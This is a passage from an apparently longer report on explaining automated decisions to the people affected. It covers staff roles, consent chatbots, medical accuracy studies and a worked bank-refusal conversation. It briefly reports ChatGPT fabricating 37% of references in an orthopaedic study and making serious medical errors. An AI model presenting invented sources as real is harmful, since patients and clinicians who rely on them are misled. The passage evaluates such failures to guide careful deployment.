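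An investigator depends on others' earlier work. ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* divides that work between several roles. A product manager specifies what explanations the system must provide, and the development team builds and tests it so that staff can extract them. "Implementers" use the results in their daily decisions. Compliance staff may deal with complaints directly, so they need a more detailed understanding of the decision and training in how to convey it. Senior managers have overall responsibility. An organisation that buys its system is still mainly responsible for making sure it can produce an explanation.

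The ICO defines implementers as people who take part in decisions that are not fully automated. A consultant who only announces an automated refusal does not fit that definition, although the ICO says its list of roles is not exhaustive. A bank should define the consultant's job separately, as passing on the written reasons, checking the customer's data with him, and referring any remaining questions. Someone should also listen to a sample of conversations and give staff feedback, since guidelines alone did not correct the HIV counsellors' overconfidence.

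When several people share the work, facts get lost each time one person briefs another, so the analyst's written text should reach the customer unchanged. One named person should also approve the reasons, or everyone may assume that somebody else has checked them.

### A chatbot in place of the staff member

Allen and colleagues imagine replacing the junior doctor in the consent process with a chatbot, which they call Consent-GPT. The patient could question it at home for weeks before the operation. It would send a transcript to the patient and her doctor. The doctor would deal with any concerns the chatbot could not settle and confirm her consent on the day. They think it would probably do better than junior doctors now do, because it would be more thorough and consistent, and people could find its mistakes in the transcripts and correct them. An important weakness, they say, is that a language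 model cannot assess its own competence in the way a junior doctor can when she recognises that a question is beyond her.

Early trials of chatbots that explain medical procedures are encouraging. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies. In one trial, patients who asked a chatbot about coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, understood the risks better than those who had the usual conversation with a doctor. In another, men who used ChatGPT before a vasectomy appointment needed 7.7 minutes with the clinician instead of 10.6, and clinicians thought the men understood more. These men still saw a clinician, so the trial is better evidence for adding a chatbot than for replacing the clinician.

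The review also includes less reassuring results. Spinal surgeons who assessed ChatGPT's answers to 139 questions judged 31% too general and found serious medical errors in 1.3%. If each answer independently carried that risk of serious error, about 12% of ten-answer conversations would include at least one. In an orthopaedic study, ChatGPT fabricated 37% of the 27 references it gave.

Most of these studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now well out of date, so the reported error rates may not apply to current models. An organisation would have to test the model it plans to use on the questions its own patients or customers ask. The test should include questions the model cannot answer, because an intermediary's most important skill may be to admit ignorance.

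Because a chatbot answers consistently, a wrong appeal deadline in its instructions can mislead everyone who asks, not just the people who speak to one mistaken clerk. But the office can find the mistake in the transcripts and correct it once. Mistakes are easier to find and correct in a chatbot with fixed answers. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* describes one from before ChatGPT that led patients through consent by fixed rules and offered more information on request. Users liked being able to control the pace. Staff can check every sentence of such a system in advance, but it cannot answer unexpected questions.

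For benefits appeals, the case is mostly theoretical. Caputo argues that, with proper testing and legal safeguards, AI could explain technical government material in accessible terms and let the public question large records cheaply. Suppose the state cut a woman's home care and a chatbot had access to her file. It could tell her that the calculation used an answer recording that she can dress without help, and she could reply that this is wrong. But if the file contained only a final score, the chatbot would have no more information than the Arkansas nurses did, and its explanation might be a guess.

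A cautious office would use fixed text for deadlines and rights, have the chatbot quote the file for facts about the case, and send everything else to a person. The office would still be responsible for the result, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. Even with a correct explanation, some claimants will also need a person to help them gather medical evidence.

### One refusal from screen to conversation

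Several of these methods can be combined in the case of the applicant with six overdrafts. The screen lists three reasons for his refusal: length of employment, overdrafts and income. Before the meeting, an analyst checks the three figures against the application and notes that the software compared him with the average applicant. She reruns the application with two overdrafts instead of six, and the model approves it. She puts all this on one page, and the consultant and the applicant each get a copy.

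| What the page contains | What the consultant can say | What the consultant should not say |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused the loan, and the consultant cannot overrule it | "An AI tool made this decision. I can't change it, but you can ask for a person to reassess it." | "I've looked at your application and I can't approve it." |
| The data used | "It used your income, your time in your job and your six overdrafts last year. Are those right?" | "There must be something on your credit file." |
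| Contributions of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2 | "Compared with the average applicant, your short time in the job counted against you most, then the overdrafts, then your income." | "People who change jobs tend not to repay." |
| The result with two overdrafts | "With two overdrafts and everything else the same, the tool would have approved you." | "Get down to two and you'll have the loan next year." |

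The consultant should then say what she does not know: "I don't know why the tool weighs overdrafts the way it does. I can't tell you whether you'd be approved next year, because your other figures or the tool may have changed by then. The tool can also be wrong. If you think it's wrong about you, I'll send your case to our credit reviewer today, and she'll write to you by the 14th."

If the customer answers that he had only two overdrafts, the consultant should not insist that the screen is right. He may have misremembered, but he may also have found the error that led to the refusal, and the reviewer can check. Before he leaves, the consultant asks what he plans to do next. If he says he only needs to stay in his job, she can remind him of the overdrafts.

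The conversation is harder if the page contains only "unstable financial situation". The consultant can still say that an AI tool made the decision and explain how to get a review. But she can truthfully say only one thing about the reason, which is, "That phrase is all the system gives me. I don't know which of your figures it refers to, and I'd be guessing if I told you." The reviewer then has to find out what the phrase refers to before the bank can claim to have explained the refusal.
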